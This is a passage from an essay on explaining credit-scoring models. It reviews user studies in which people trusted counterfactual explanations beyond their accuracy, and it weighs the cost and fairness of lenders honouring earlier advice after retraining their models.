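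People also tend to trust counterfactuals more than their accuracy justifies. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge a driver to be over the alcohol limit, based on five features such as weight and units drunk. During training, participants saw the app's answer after each prediction, along with either a counterfactual ("if John had drunk 3 units instead of 5"), a causal explanation ("because he drank 5 units") or a plain description of the result. They then judged new cases without help.

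Counterfactuals led to more accurate predictions than descriptions did, but not more accurate than causal explanations (which name the responsible feature, as a short attribution does). Yet people found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. They also found explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, easier to understand than explanations about continuous quantities. This matters for loans because income and debt are continuous.

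The fraud-review study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy for attributions. Warren and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people were less accurate at working out how to change a case than at predicting its outcome. An applicant who understands the model well from an explanation may therefore still be unable to work out what to do.

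In the experiments on Tom's salary and on drinking, no participant saw conflicting explanations of the same decision or followed advice that failed under a later model. The results don't show whether people would trust an explanation less after learning that it had changed, or whether they would blame the model, the explanation or themselves. Krishna and colleagues studied conflicting attributions, but with practitioners, who can look up the methods and run them again, unlike an applicant who gets two different reasons for her refusal.

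### Should lenders honour their advice?

Even if the law doesn't protect applicants when a lender updates its model, the lender could promise to honour its counterfactuals for a fixed period by approving anyone whom either the old or the new model accepts.

The cost depends on why the models differ. Suppose a lender gains 1,000 from each loan that a borrower repays and loses 9,000 on each default, so that it breaks even at a default rate of 10 per cent. Out of 10,000 applicants, 200 are acceptable only to the old model. If 12 per cent of them would default, each loan costs the lender an average of

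$$0.12 \times 9{,}000 - 0.88 \times 1{,}000 = 200$$

and honouring the old advice costs 40,000 in total. If the old model had missed a serious risk and 30 per cent would default, the average cost rises to 2,000 and the total to 400,000.

When the old and new models differ only because of chance in training and predict equally well, people accepted only by the old model should be about as risky as those accepted only by the new one. Honouring the advice then costs the lender little beyond the expense of running two models.

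The estimate of 200 applicants could be too low, because people who know that the old rules are about to expire, and that the new ones would exclude them, have a reason to apply quickly. A lender could limit the promise to people who had received advice and followed it, but that would bring back the unfairness that Dutta and colleagues object to.

Some old models shouldn't get a grace period. If the lender replaced a model because it favoured men, continuing to approve everyone whom that model accepts would prolong the unfairness. Honouring the advice can also hurt the applicant. If new data show that people with her level of debt often default, she may get a loan that she can't repay. In such cases, the lender could have a person review her application again instead of approving it automatically, though she would lose the certainty that made the promise valuable.

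How long the promise lasts should depend on the advice. An applicant can close an account in a week, but raising her income from 38 to 40 may take a year, so a promise that lasts six months might be useless to her. The lender should also state the conditions, such as a debt of no more than 20.

With these limits, the proposal seems reasonable for ordinary loans. It is fairer than asking every applicant to aim far past the threshold in case the lender retrains its model. It doesn't work as well for jobs, because an employer with one vacancy would have to turn away one candidate to honour its advice to another. The employer could reasonably promise an interview at most.
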